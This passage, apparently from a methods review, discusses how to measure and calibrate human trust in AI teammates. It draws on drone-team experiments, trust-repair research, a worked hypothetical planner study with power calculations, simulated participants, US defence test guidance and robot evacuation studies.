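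Scoring recovery as a yes or no also loses information. With a time limit of around 400 seconds, a team that recovers in one minute gets the same score as a team that takes six. Recording the recovery time would show this difference. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* goes further, using changes in entropy over time to measure how the team's communication, the controls and the aircraft reorganise.

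### Training teams for failure

Johnson and colleagues tested whether training could prepare teams for such failures. They gave ten teams coordination training, ten trust-calibration training and ten control training. An experimenter again posed as the pilot. Each team saw 30 minutes of slides, then flew a practice mission and five scored missions. The first scored mission had no failures, and the other four had two each.

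| Training | What was different | Communication | Trust in the pilot | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | In practice, the pilot sent or requested essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60 | Higher ratio of pushes to pulls than both other groups | Not clearly different from control | Better than control for autonomy failures, no different for automation failures |
| Trust calibration | The slides warned of malfunctions. In practice, the pilot was slow to reply and a researcher told participants to resend their messages | Not clearly different from control | Higher than both other groups after the last mission, on one question | Not clearly better than control |

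The pilot's quicker messages in the practice mission seem to have had a lasting effect on its teammates. The pilot went back to its usual timing for the scored missions, but the teams with coordination training still sent more information for each request. Johnson and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that one member's timing and habits spread to the rest of the team.

Coordination training helped teams recover from autonomy failures, but no training helped them recover from automation failures. The researchers had expected coordination training to help with automation failures, and calibration training to help with autonomy failures by encouraging people to persist with a pilot they knew was unreliable. They suggest that coordination training taught people to carry out a routine promptly, which was enough when the pilot was confused, but when a display failed, the team had to find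 a new route for the information, which nobody had practised.

Only the teams with coordination training beat the control group at recovery, but they trusted the pilot less at the end than teams with calibration training did. Trust may have mattered little because participants who distrusted the pilot couldn't take over the aircraft. They could only keep sending messages or give up. An exercise can show whether calibrated trust improves decisions only if people have a reasonable alternative to relying on the AI.

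It is also doubtful that the calibration training calibrated trust. Participants who received it agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the last mission as after the first, despite the pilot's failures. Johnson and colleagues think these teams had expected failures and so were not disappointed. But if the warnings had lowered expectations, these teams should have trusted the pilot less than the other groups did after the first mission, and the paper reports a difference only after the last. The training may instead have taught people to excuse the pilot's mistakes. Asking participants how often they expected the pilot to succeed would have helped settle this. Training had no significant effect on responses to a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

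There are also reasons to be cautious about the statistics. Teams with coordination training processed targets more efficiently than the control group, but the analysis treats hundreds of targets as independent observations even though only ten teams received each type of training. The figures reported for the ratio of pushes to pulls are consistent with 33 teams, not the 30 in the study.

### Trust violation and repair

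A trust violation happens when the AI falls short of what a person expected and she trusts it less as a result. Trust repair is an attempt to restore that trust, for example with an apology or an explanation. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, pair trust repair with "dampening", which lowers expectations that are too high. The warnings in Johnson and colleagues' slides are an example.

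Repairing trust improves calibration only if trust has fallen below the level the AI's performance justifies. In the online search game, the failing robot's apology repaired trust but made the players' decisions worse. Explanations can have the same problem. In the experiment reported in *CRiDiT* (2026), one type of explanation raised people's trust on three of the four occasions when they already trusted the system too much. Evaluators should therefore judge repair by whether it narrows the gap between expected and actual success, not by whether trust rises.

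Recalibration may also take longer when the AI improves than when it gets worse. *When to Trust the Machine* cites two earlier studies in which trust fell faster after errors than it rose after successes. An exercise that ends while the AI is still failing can't detect this difference. If the AI's accuracy returns to 90% later in the mission, the evaluator can compare the second recalibration time with the first.

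How far trust should fall depends on why the AI failed. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) describes a search game with separate team and individual scores. A robot can let the team down by collecting one kind of target, which suggests poor performance, or another, which suggests a lack of integrity. Poor performance is a reason to check the robot's work, but if the robot seems to put its own score first, that is also a reason to doubt its reports. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, an experimenter played an AI teammate that acted ethically or unethically in three missions. The unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust.

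Most research on recalibration considers only how the person adjusts, but in de Visser and colleagues' model the AI adjusts too. Each partner predicts how trustworthy the other is, judges the risk of working together, and decides how closely to monitor the other or how formally to agree on who does what. When a prediction is wrong, the partner revises it. Both also keep a running balance of how much the other has helped or hindered them, which the researchers call relationship equity. For example, a pilot might start checking a drone after it makes two mistakes, and the drone might start asking the pilot for confirmation after the pilot misses two of its messages.

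Researchers can measure the same gap for the AI by comparing how often the drone expects the pilot to respond with how often she does. *How should an AI trust its human teammates?* explores which visible behaviours an AI could use to judge whether a person can do a task and will do it. But mutual adjustment makes experiments harder to interpret. If the drone becomes more cautious whenever the pilot seems wary, its trustworthiness depends partly on her trust, and the experimenter no longer controls it. The model also allows either partner to influence the other's trust deliberately, and an AI might do so even when that trust is already accurate. Researchers also have no agreed unit for measuring relationship equity.

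Trust also has to change for the right team member. De Visser and colleagues summarise an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants supervised four drones that identified targets in images. In one version all four drones were always right, and in another, one was right only 70% of the time. Some participants knew how accurate each drone was. They checked the faulty drone most, but they also checked the three perfect drones more than people did when all four were perfect. Participants who didn't know the accuracies didn't check the faulty drone significantly more than the other drones or trust it significantly less. Participants checked best when they had both accuracy information and practice scenarios.

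Changing how an AI talks may do much less. In a rescue game on a simple grid, 54 people worked with an AI teammate that used four communication styles, based on the idea that trust depends on a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Trust rose slightly between the early and late parts of the game, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.116), and the styles generally made no clear difference to trust or calibration. The exception was the style that stressed benevolence, which was associated with lower trust late in the game. People may have wanted evidence that the AI was competent more than assurances that it meant well. However, one significant result among several tests could be chance.

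Calibration late in the game (how well people's reliance matched the AI's performance) explained about 95% of the variation in team performance. A figure that high suggests the two measures partly capture the same thing. If successful suggestions count towards both, the measures will rise together whatever people think of the AI. Comparing early and late trust also can't show whether people recalibrated unless the evaluator knows how much the AI's trustworthiness changed in between.

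### Slow drift and rare errors

Results from sudden, scripted failures may not apply well to real missions, where an AI could get worse gradually or make a serious mistake once in hundreds of decisions. A sudden failure is easy to notice, and participants in an experiment may be waiting for one.

Some evidence supports the critic. In *CRiDiT*, people's trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases in which the system got worse, and experts did no better than non-experts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on a language model's advice from the first trial, 83% of the time in one experiment, and needed feedback on the correct answers to rely on it less. The tablet in the F-16 simulator gave pilots such feedback after every contact. In a real attack, a pilot may never learn whether she hit a decoy, so recalibration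 times from the simulator are probably too short.

Recalibration time also doesn't suit slow drift. Suppose an AI's accuracy falls by 2 points a minute, from 90% to 50% over 20 minutes, and an operator's estimates are always five minutes out of date. Her estimates are never off by more than 2 × 5 = 10 points, so with a tolerance of 10 points she never counts as miscalibrated, despite the delay. A better measure is the lag, which the evaluator finds by shifting her estimates back in time until they best match the AI's actual accuracy.

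Rare errors are harder to study because most missions won't contain any. If an AI is right 99% of the time, 82% of missions with 20 contacts will have no errors. An evaluator would need about 300 contacts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Making errors more common would solve that problem but would also teach participants to expect them.

One solution is to plant a single error late in a long series of correct outputs and count how many people catch it. Each person then provides only one yes-or-no result. If 14 of 28 people caught the error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The evaluator also can't reuse the participants, because they would now be looking for another error.

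Sudden failures are still useful because they give a clear starting point for measuring recalibration. A poor result is also informative, because a team that misses a sudden 40-point drop in accuracy is unlikely to notice the same drop spread over an hour, though even a team that notices the sudden drop within a minute might miss the gradual one.

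## Designing the exercise

Suppose a crew receives new orders during a mission but keeps following an AI that is still planning for the old ones. The crew may not have read the orders, or they may have read them and trusted the AI anyway. An evaluator can tell which happened only if the designers built the mission so that the two cases leave different records in the log.

### One study from question to data

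A hypothetical study illustrates the decisions an evaluator has to make. It tests whether crews who have learned that an AI planner is reliable are more likely to keep following it when their orders change.

Two people sit in a simulator and direct four drones past enemy air defences. The commander receives orders by text message. The operator works with the planner, which proposes a route at 20 points during a 40-minute mission. Each time, the crew either accepts the proposal or takes the one alternative route. The original orders are to reach as many targets as possible. In some missions, new orders arrive halfway through and tell the crew to bring all four drones home. The planner doesn't receive them and goes on planning for the original orders.

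Half of the crews work with a reliable planner and half with an unreliable one. The two planners differ only in the first ten decisions. After that, they make the same ten proposals, all of which are right under the original orders. Five are also right under the new orders. In the other five decisions, which we can call the conflict decisions, both planners propose sending the drones on a quick route past a missile battery, which is wrong under the new orders.

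| Proposals that are right | Reliable planner | Unreliable planner |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions 1–10 | 9 | 6 |
| Decisions 11–20, original orders | 10 | 10 |
| Decisions 11–20, new orders | 5 | 5 |

Each crew keeps the same planner for two missions, because first impressions of one planner could affect how people treat the other. One mission has new orders and the other doesn't. Half of the crews fly the mission with new orders first, and the evaluator alternates two maps between the missions. The two mission sequences and two maps make four arrangements, so the number of crews per planner should be a multiple of four. The evaluator assigns crews to planners and arrangements at random.

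| Choice | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| All crews see the same proposals in the second half | Crews with one planner followed more advice because the advice was better |
| When the orders don't change, a routine message of the same length arrives instead | The interruption changed the crew's behaviour |
| The evaluator balances the order of missions and the maps | Practice, tiredness or an easier map produced the difference |
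| The crew sees the result of each of the first ten decisions and no results after that | The crew stopped following the planner because of bad results, not because of the orders |
| The log records when the operator hears about the new orders | The crew followed the planner because the operator didn't know the orders had changed |

Even when the order is balanced, a crew whose orders changed in the first mission may expect the same in the second. The evaluator can reduce this effect by telling all crews beforehand that orders may change in any mission, and can check for it by analysing each crew's first mission separately.

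The evaluator also has to establish the ground truth before the first crew arrives. One way is to run both routes many times in a constructive simulation, under both sets of orders, and drop any decision where neither route is clearly better. Each decision should start from fixed drone positions so that an early choice doesn't change the right answer to a later one. Fixed positions make scoring possible, but they remove the long chains of consequences found in real missions.

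Part of one crew's log might look like this:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Exercise control | New orders reach the commander's screen |
| 20:14 | Commander | Opens the orders |
| 20:41 | Commander | Tells the operator to bring all drones home |
| 21:05 | Planner | Proposes the quick route past the battery |
| 21:19 | Operator | Opens the threat map |
| 21:32 | Operator | Accepts the proposal |

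The operator knew about the orders and looked at the map but still accepted the wrong route, so better communication wouldn't have helped this crew. Without the third event, the evaluator might have concluded that it would have.

The evaluator should choose one main measure in advance, because a study with 20 unrelated measures will on average produce one significant result by chance. Here it is each crew's response to the new orders: the share of conflict proposals the crew accepts under the original orders minus the share it accepts under the new ones. Recording how often the crew verifies proposals, and how many of the next ten it expects to be right, would help explain the result. Suppose the averages are:

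| Planner | Accepted, original orders | Accepted, new orders | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Unreliable | 70% | 15% | 55 points |

In missions with new orders, crews with the reliable planner accepted bad advice 45 points more often. They also accepted the same advice 20 points more often when it was good, so only the remaining 25 points are evidence that a reliable planner makes crews respond less to new orders. An evaluator who ran only the missions with new orders would not see the 20-point difference and would overestimate the effect.

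The study can't measure complementarity, because no crew works without the planner. That would take a third mission, flown without it.

### Three ways to supply the AI

The planner's proposals in this study come from a script. The evaluator could instead use a real planner or the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person writes the proposals while the crew believes a machine is writing them. Experimenters used this method in the drone studies when they posed as a synthetic pilot.

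| Source of the AI's behaviour | Gain in control | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | Least: the evaluator can fix the software version and its inputs but not choose when it makes mistakes | Least, though the results apply only to that version |
| Script with planted errors | Most: every crew sees the same errors at the same moments | The AI can't answer questions or adapt to the crew, and its errors may be unlike real ones |
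| Hidden person | Moderate: the AI can hold a conversation and still fail on cue | Its timing, tact and common sense are human, and they vary from day to day |

Holland and colleagues favour using the actual software, but then crews will see different numbers of errors and learn different things about the same planner. If the planner is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about 35% of crews will see no errors in the first ten decisions, and 26% will see two or more.

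The evaluator can regain some control by changing what the real software receives. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends an interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, inject software faults and override control algorithms. For example, if the evaluator removes a missile battery from the planner's map, the planner will make its own mistake at a time the evaluator chose. The guidebook acknowledges that these changes may not capture the complexity of real environments.

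Another option is to record the real planner's proposals in advance and replay them. All crews then see the same real errors. Replayed proposals go out of date if the crew's earlier choices have moved the drones, much as the suggested routes did in the tornado rescue missions. Replay works here because every decision starts from fixed positions.

Planted errors also have to be detectable but not obvious. Every crew will reject a route that goes into a mountain, however much they trust the planner. If nothing on the screen indicates that a route is wrong, a crew can reject it only by luck. The evaluator can base the errors on failures of real planners and try them on a few people first.

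A hidden person is useful when teammates need to talk freely, but can influence the result without meaning to. The quicker pilot in the coordination training, for example, seems to have changed how its teammates communicated afterwards. A hidden person who answers slightly faster in one condition could create the effect the study is looking for. Written rules should specify what this person says and how long they wait, and someone who doesn't know the condition should check the transcripts. After the exercise, the evaluator should ask participants whether they suspected a person, and then tell them the truth.

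Current language models could take over many of these conversations. An evaluator would have to check that the model made the planted errors and no others.

### Why each crew counts once

The two people in a crew share a planner, hear each other's opinions of it, and make one decision together. If the commander distrusts the planner, the operator probably will too. The evaluator also assigned planners to crews, not individuals. So 24 crews with the reliable planner provide 24 independent results, even though 48 people took part.

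Ratings from individuals can add some information. How much they add depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how alike members of a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always give the same answer. The design effect shows how much this likeness shrinks the sample:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of observations per group and ICC is the intraclass correlation. For 60 people in 30 pairs with an ICC of 0.3, it is 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.3. Dividing 60 by 1.3 gives about 46, so the 60 ratings give about as much information as ratings from 46 unrelated people.

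The formula also applies to repeated decisions by the same crew. Ten crews that each process 50 targets produce 500 results. If the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the 500 results count as about 85 independent ones. With 200 targets each, the 2,000 results count as about 96. The effective number cannot exceed the number of crews divided by the ICC, here 100, so adding more targets soon helps very little. Treating every target as independent, as the analysis of the coordination training did, can make chance differences look significant.

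Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups of teams at the usual 5% significance threshold, that means:

| Teams per condition | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 17 | 1.0 |
| 26 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

Several of the experiments on drone teams had ten teams per condition. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.3 standard deviations, which is so large that the average team in the better condition would outperform about 90% of teams in the other. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, the study will miss it about four times out of five. When it does find a significant difference, the measured difference has to be at least 0.94 standard deviations, almost twice the true one.

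In the planner study, each crew contributes one number, its response to the new orders. If these numbers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 24 crews per planner are enough to detect a difference of about 20 points, and therefore the 25-point difference in the example. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 crews per planner.

An evaluator who can recruit only 20 crews should ask a question that compares each crew with itself across two missions, such as whether crews respond to new orders at all. Subtracting one mission's result from the other removes whatever is peculiar to that crew, so similarity between a crew's results makes a difference between missions easier to detect. If the two results have a correlation of 0.5, 20 crews are enough to detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. Splitting the same crews into two groups would double the smallest detectable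 difference to about 1.3 standard deviations.

### From constructive runs to the live range

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to start with mostly constructive simulation and add virtual and live elements as the system matures, mainly so that they can find faults early and in a controlled environment. The same order suits research on teams, because researchers can use each kind of simulation to study a different question.

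Constructive runs can show which missions are worth giving to people. The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, threats and other factors can combine into billions or trillions of situations, far too many to test. It recommends software that searches for conditions in which a small change makes a large difference to the outcome. In the planner study, the evaluator could start with 60 candidate decisions and run them with simulated crews that follow one of three rules:

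- always accept the planner's proposal
- always reject it
- accept it until the orders change, then reject any proposal that conflicts with the new orders

If the first rule scores as well as the third in a mission, the evaluator can't use that mission to tell whether a crew followed the planner too long, and should drop it.

The virtual study with real crews then tests whether the planner's reliability affects how the crews respond. A live exercise might involve only six crews, too few to measure the 25-point difference again, but it can still check assumptions built into the simulator. For instance, the commander in the sample log took 27 seconds to pass on the orders after opening them. If this usually takes 90 seconds over a real radio, the evaluator can add the extra delay to the simulator and repeat the virtual study.

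Live exercises also need safeguards, which can affect the measurements. The guidebook recommends runtime assurance, software that monitors the AI and can take control if it does something dangerous. According to the guidebook, this can increase people's confidence in the system. A crew might therefore accept a risky route because it trusts the safeguard rather than the planner. The evaluator should log every time the safeguard intervenes and ask the crew separately about its trust in the safeguard and in the planner.

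A hazard analysis before the exercise may also help. The guidebook describes how experts analysed a planned flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The test had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. They found, for example, that the procedures for handing control between the human and the AI were sometimes ambiguous. Such ambiguity also makes measurement harder, because an evaluator can't tell whether a person relied on the AI if nobody was sure which of them was in control.

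### Making the records line up

A mixed exercise produces several logs, and their clocks may not be synchronized. Suppose the commander tells the operator about new orders, as at 20:41 in the sample log, and three seconds later she accepts a conflict proposal on a tablet whose clock is five seconds slow. The combined log will show her accepting the proposal two seconds before she heard about the orders, so a failure to act on them will look like a delay in communicating them.

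Loper and Sitterle point out that live and virtual simulations run in real time because people make decisions in them, while constructive simulations can run faster or slower than real time. Linking them requires a common time and a correct order of events. Network delays can make a response reach the log before the event that prompted it. The evaluator should therefore record both when each message was sent and when it appeared on the recipient's screen.

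How closely the recorders' clocks must agree depends on the measure. An error of one second hardly matters if recalibration takes six minutes, but it would spoil a comparison of how two people's pupils change from moment to moment. Sending the same signal to every recorder at the start and end of a mission shows how far the clocks differ and whether they drifted.

Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS), the High Level Architecture (HLA) and the Test and Training Enabling Architecture (TENA) are technical standards that give simulators a common way to exchange data such as an object's type, position and speed. Loper and Sitterle warn that standards don't ensure that the data means the same thing in each system. One simulator might record "accepted" when the operator taps a route, and another when the drone starts flying it. Unless the evaluator and everyone who supplies a log agree on one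 definition, crews on the second simulator will seem to decide more slowly.

### Simulated participants

Recruiting 48 crews is expensive, and some researchers hope to replace people with models of them. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, discuss "human digital twins", models designed to reproduce human responses, and use language models to generate what the twins say. They argue that twins save money and recruiting time, and that researchers can vary traits that are hard to control in real participants, such as a general tendency to trust machines.

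Nguyen and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt what twins show about trust. Language models may have trouble with the numerical scales on questionnaires, and converting their answers to another scale is unreliable because people's answers depend on how a scale is presented. Many twins represent the order of events but not the time between them, so they can't show how long recalibration takes. In an abstract simulation, it may be hard to distinguish accepting a recommendation from delegating a decision without seeing a recommendation.

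Nguyen and colleagues suggest that twins may answer repeated questionnaires more consistently than people do. An evaluator needs to know how much people vary in order to decide how many crews to recruit, so twins that vary too little will make a small study look sufficient.

Simpler simulated people don't use language. *When to Trust the Machine* reports on 24,000 simulated drivers who each made 1,000 decisions with an automated driving assistant. No real people took part. The researchers set the average learning rate to 0.30 after errors and 0.10 after successes, so trust fell three times as fast after errors as it rose after successes. The paper presents this difference as a result, although the researchers had built it into the simulation.

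The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion, that showing drivers the assistant's confidence, reasoning and uncertainty reduced the gap between trust and reliability by 42.5%. A simulated driver can't read an explanation, so any effect of the explanation must come from a rule the researchers wrote. Running that rule 24 million times doesn't make it more likely to describe people.

Such models can still be useful for working out what an assumption implies. Suppose trust moves 10% of the way towards 100% after each success and 30% of the way towards zero after each error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, trust will settle at an average of 75%, where the gains and losses balance. People who followed this rule would keep undertrusting the AI however long they used it. An evaluator could test whether real operators do this.

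Twins could also help find flaws in a scenario before people see it. If several twins misread the new orders, the wording may be ambiguous. Before using twins as evidence about trust, researchers would have to show that the twins predict human behaviour in conditions not used to build them. In the planner study, researchers could record the twins' predictions before any crew flies, then compare the predicted averages, variation between crews and timing with the human data. Even a close match wouldn't show that the twins predict how people respond to a very different AI.

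### What US defence guidance asks for

Military testing has traditionally focused on whether the machine works. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) argues that it has neglected how the machine fits in with its operators, which may affect performance. Recent US guidance pays more attention to this. The US defence department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre.

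The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which establishes whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual requires testers to evaluate how the AI interacts with the human-machine team. Its measures include how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle, which the manual calls "workload". It covers the operators' own workload less directly, by calling for cognitive and physiological assessments.

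Guidance for testing during development goes further. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook from February, names calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas testers should cover. The September guidebook on autonomous systems groups its team measures under three headings:

- **Roles and control:** whether the requirements for authority, responsibility and handing over control are clear enough to test
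- **Situation awareness:** how well the people and the AI perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next
- **Communication and collaboration:** whether teammates share necessary information in time and coordinate their actions

It suggests measuring accuracy, response time and how far the team fulfils the commander's intent, and checking whether performance drops when operators are tired, stressed or busy. The emphasis of testing should depend on the person's role. If the person makes each decision, testers should check whether the interface presents recommendations clearly enough for them to make an informed choice. If the person supervises the AI, testers should check whether the system detects problems and alerts the supervisor, and whether the supervisor responds effectively. If the AI acts without a person, testers should check that it stays within its instructions.

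Evaluators can use the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook as a checklist of what to measure, but they need other sources for how to measure it. The guidebook says that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature", and that evaluation needs more than questionnaires. Its section on team performance gives no formulas, pass marks or minimum numbers of teams. The guidebook presents calibrated trust as a benefit of testing but doesn't explain how to calculate whether trust is calibrated.

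The documents also have gaps in their coverage of AI planners. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because procedures for testing them aren't mature. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that don't act physically. If the planner in the invented study were a language model that only recommended routes, neither the manual nor the September guidebook would cover it, though the February guidebook might. The September guidebook would apply if the planner steered the drones itself.

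## Whether results carry over to real missions

Suppose a crew's estimates of an AI planner's accuracy stay within a few points of the truth through a month of simulator missions. The evaluator would like to conclude that the crew's trust will also be calibrated on real missions. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The crew has about as much to lose in the exercise as on the mission.
2. The people who will use the AI are like the people who took part.
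3. The situations they will meet are like the ones in the exercise.
4. The AI is the same.

None of these has to hold exactly. A difference between the exercise and the mission spoils calibration only if it changes trust and trustworthiness by different amounts. If heavy rain makes the drones 10 points less accurate and the pilot expects them to be 10 points less accurate, her trust is still calibrated. Higher stakes and different people mainly affect trust, new software mainly affects trustworthiness, and unfamiliar situations can affect both.

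### Something to lose

Trust involves a risk of harm, and a simulator removes most of that risk. A pilot who attacks a decoy on a tablet loses points. If she could lose her aircraft, she might check every score, or she might readily accept whatever guidance was available.

The best-known evidence is ten years old and comes from a simulated fire rather than a military mission. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let people see how well a robot guided them before staging the emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the experiment. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, didn't know what the study was about. A hidden researcher steered the robot as it led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others,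 it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

While the volunteer sat in a closed room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, not to the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. Everyone followed the robot, even if it had guided them badly earlier. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

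The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had failed. In simulations without a realistic emergency, participants hadn't trusted a robot after it made mistakes. The group had worked with virtual buildings from early on. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, by Robinette and Howard, 15 volunteers each went through seven simulated scenarios. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) gives figures from a later virtual experiment with remote participants, in which either one robot led people all the way to an exit or several robots stood at corners and directed people from one to the next.

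| Share who followed the robot's guidance | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Led all the way | 75% | 60% |
| Led all the way, crowd running the other way | 45% | under 12% |
| Directed from robot to robot | 27% | 19% |
| Directed from robot to robot, crowd running the other way | 2% | 3% |

An evaluator who had only the virtual data would have predicted that a robot usually loses some of its followers after making a mistake, but the robot in the staged fire lost none.

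The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered explanations unrelated to the stakes. Participants may have known they were safe, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. If so, the study is evidence about obedient volunteers rather than people in danger. The comparison also changes several things at once, since the volunteers faced a physical robot as well as smoke in the hallway.

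Newer studies complicate the contrast. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people and found that about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a virtual-reality replication of a physical evacuation study, with closely matching exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot. Immersive virtual reality may therefore reproduce behaviour that remote simulations miss. But neither abstract mentions the robot failing beforehand, so it is unclear whether people in virtual reality would also follow a robot they had just seen fail.

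A simulation cannot fully reproduce the stakes of a real mission. As Wagner notes, a convincing fake emergency may make participants panic, while an unconvincing one produces data of uncertain value. An evaluator can at least vary the stakes she controls. If pilots accept 20% of wrong scores when an error costs them $5 and 35% when it costs them $50, she has good reason not to extrapolate to a real attack. If the rate stays at 20%, the result is somewhat reassuring, though losing $50 is still far less serious than losing an aircraft.

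### Who takes part

Most studies of appropriate reliance recruited laypeople. It is hard to predict in which direction professionals will differ, because they are better at spotting the AI's errors but also have established ways of working without it. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes live gunnery with crewed and robotic vehicles. Teams often reached qualifying scores but reported low to moderate trust, and the soldiers did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the technology. A study of students who had never done those tasks by hand would probably not show this.

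Military participants can be unrepresentative too. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, asked a crew developing tactics for the new drone wingmen why there wasn't more resistance to them. A young fighter pilot answered that the drones were going to save pilots' lives. People who volunteer for such a unit, or whose job is to make a new aircraft work, may well trust the aircraft more than an ordinary squadron would.

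Participants in a simulation may also know each other less well than members of a real crew. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) observes that in the best small units, soldiers can recognise each other's silhouette and gait in the dark. Two people who met in a laboratory that morning cannot do this, and they may be slower to notice that a partner is uneasy about the AI's advice, or more reluctant to contradict a partner who likes it. Recruiting crews that already work together removes this problem but leaves fewer people to recruit from.

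### Rebuilding a live exercise in the simulator

A US Army laboratory has tried to make simulated situations more realistic by first recording what goes wrong when soldiers use the machines. The work is part of the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon set up in 2023. The Center aims to develop standard ways to show that military AI is trustworthy and to measure whether people trust it appropriately. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* put the Center's initial funding at about $20 million and named Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as coordinator.

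Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the part that concerns weapons. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. Three of the events led from one to the next:

1. Thirteen soldiers fought two battles as a table-top game, first without robots and then with the armed drones and four-legged robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040.
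2. Researchers joined soldiers for a force-on-force exercise, in which units fight each other with simulated munitions. They recorded the operators with body cameras and microphones. Eleven members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the company's missions.
3. The researchers built a virtual environment that included the difficulties and errors they had seen in both events. Twenty-six soldiers used a simulated drone and robot in it, while the researchers measured their performance, reliance and trust.

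According to the paper's abstract, the terrain, controllers and systems in the virtual version came from the live exercise, but according to the main text, the terrain and scenarios came from the table-top game. Either way, the method makes planted errors more realistic because they came from soldiers and machines in earlier events. The evaluator can also repeat them for every crew.

Mezzacappa and colleagues also wrote their own trust survey. They considered existing questionnaires too general for weapons and noted that these were based mainly on data from civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. With advice from soldiers at West Point, they asked participants how the AI compared with a "battle buddy" at staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision.

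The survey has not worked well so far. A statistical analysis sorted the answers from three events into four groups. Three made some sense. They covered whether the machine follows the plan and functions, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth group was positive statements about trust that counted in the wrong direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they attribute some of the trouble to questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

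Their paper gives no trust scores from any event and doesn't compare the virtual soldiers with the live ones. In 2025 they were still collecting and analysing data. Even the full scores wouldn't show whether trust in the virtual version matches trust in the field, because the events involved different soldiers, machines and tasks. Testing this would require the same soldiers to do the same mission in both settings, with half of them starting in the simulator.

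*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this with civilians, although each person did only one version. Twenty-eight people guarded computer servers in two campus buildings while patrol robots sent alerts about intruders. Half walked around the real buildings. The other half did the task on a screen, in a virtual copy with the same floor plans and robot routes, using an avatar that moved at the participant's measured walking speed.

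Trust ratings, situation awareness and performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Dallas and colleagues count the trust result as support for their prediction that trust would be comparable. But with 14 people in each group, they had 80% power to detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. Showing that two groups are within half a standard deviation of each other takes about 70 people per group.

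Participants' behavior seems to have differed more than their questionnaire answers. In the real buildings, they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and called the robots "pagers" or "glorified security cameras". Some wanted to see an intruder for themselves before an alert arrived. On screen, participants patrolled more often and described the robots as assistants. The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each came from, so they may have been biased toward finding the contrast they expected. Some of the difference may also have a practical explanation, since walking between real buildings is tiring and several people complained that their avatar was too slow.

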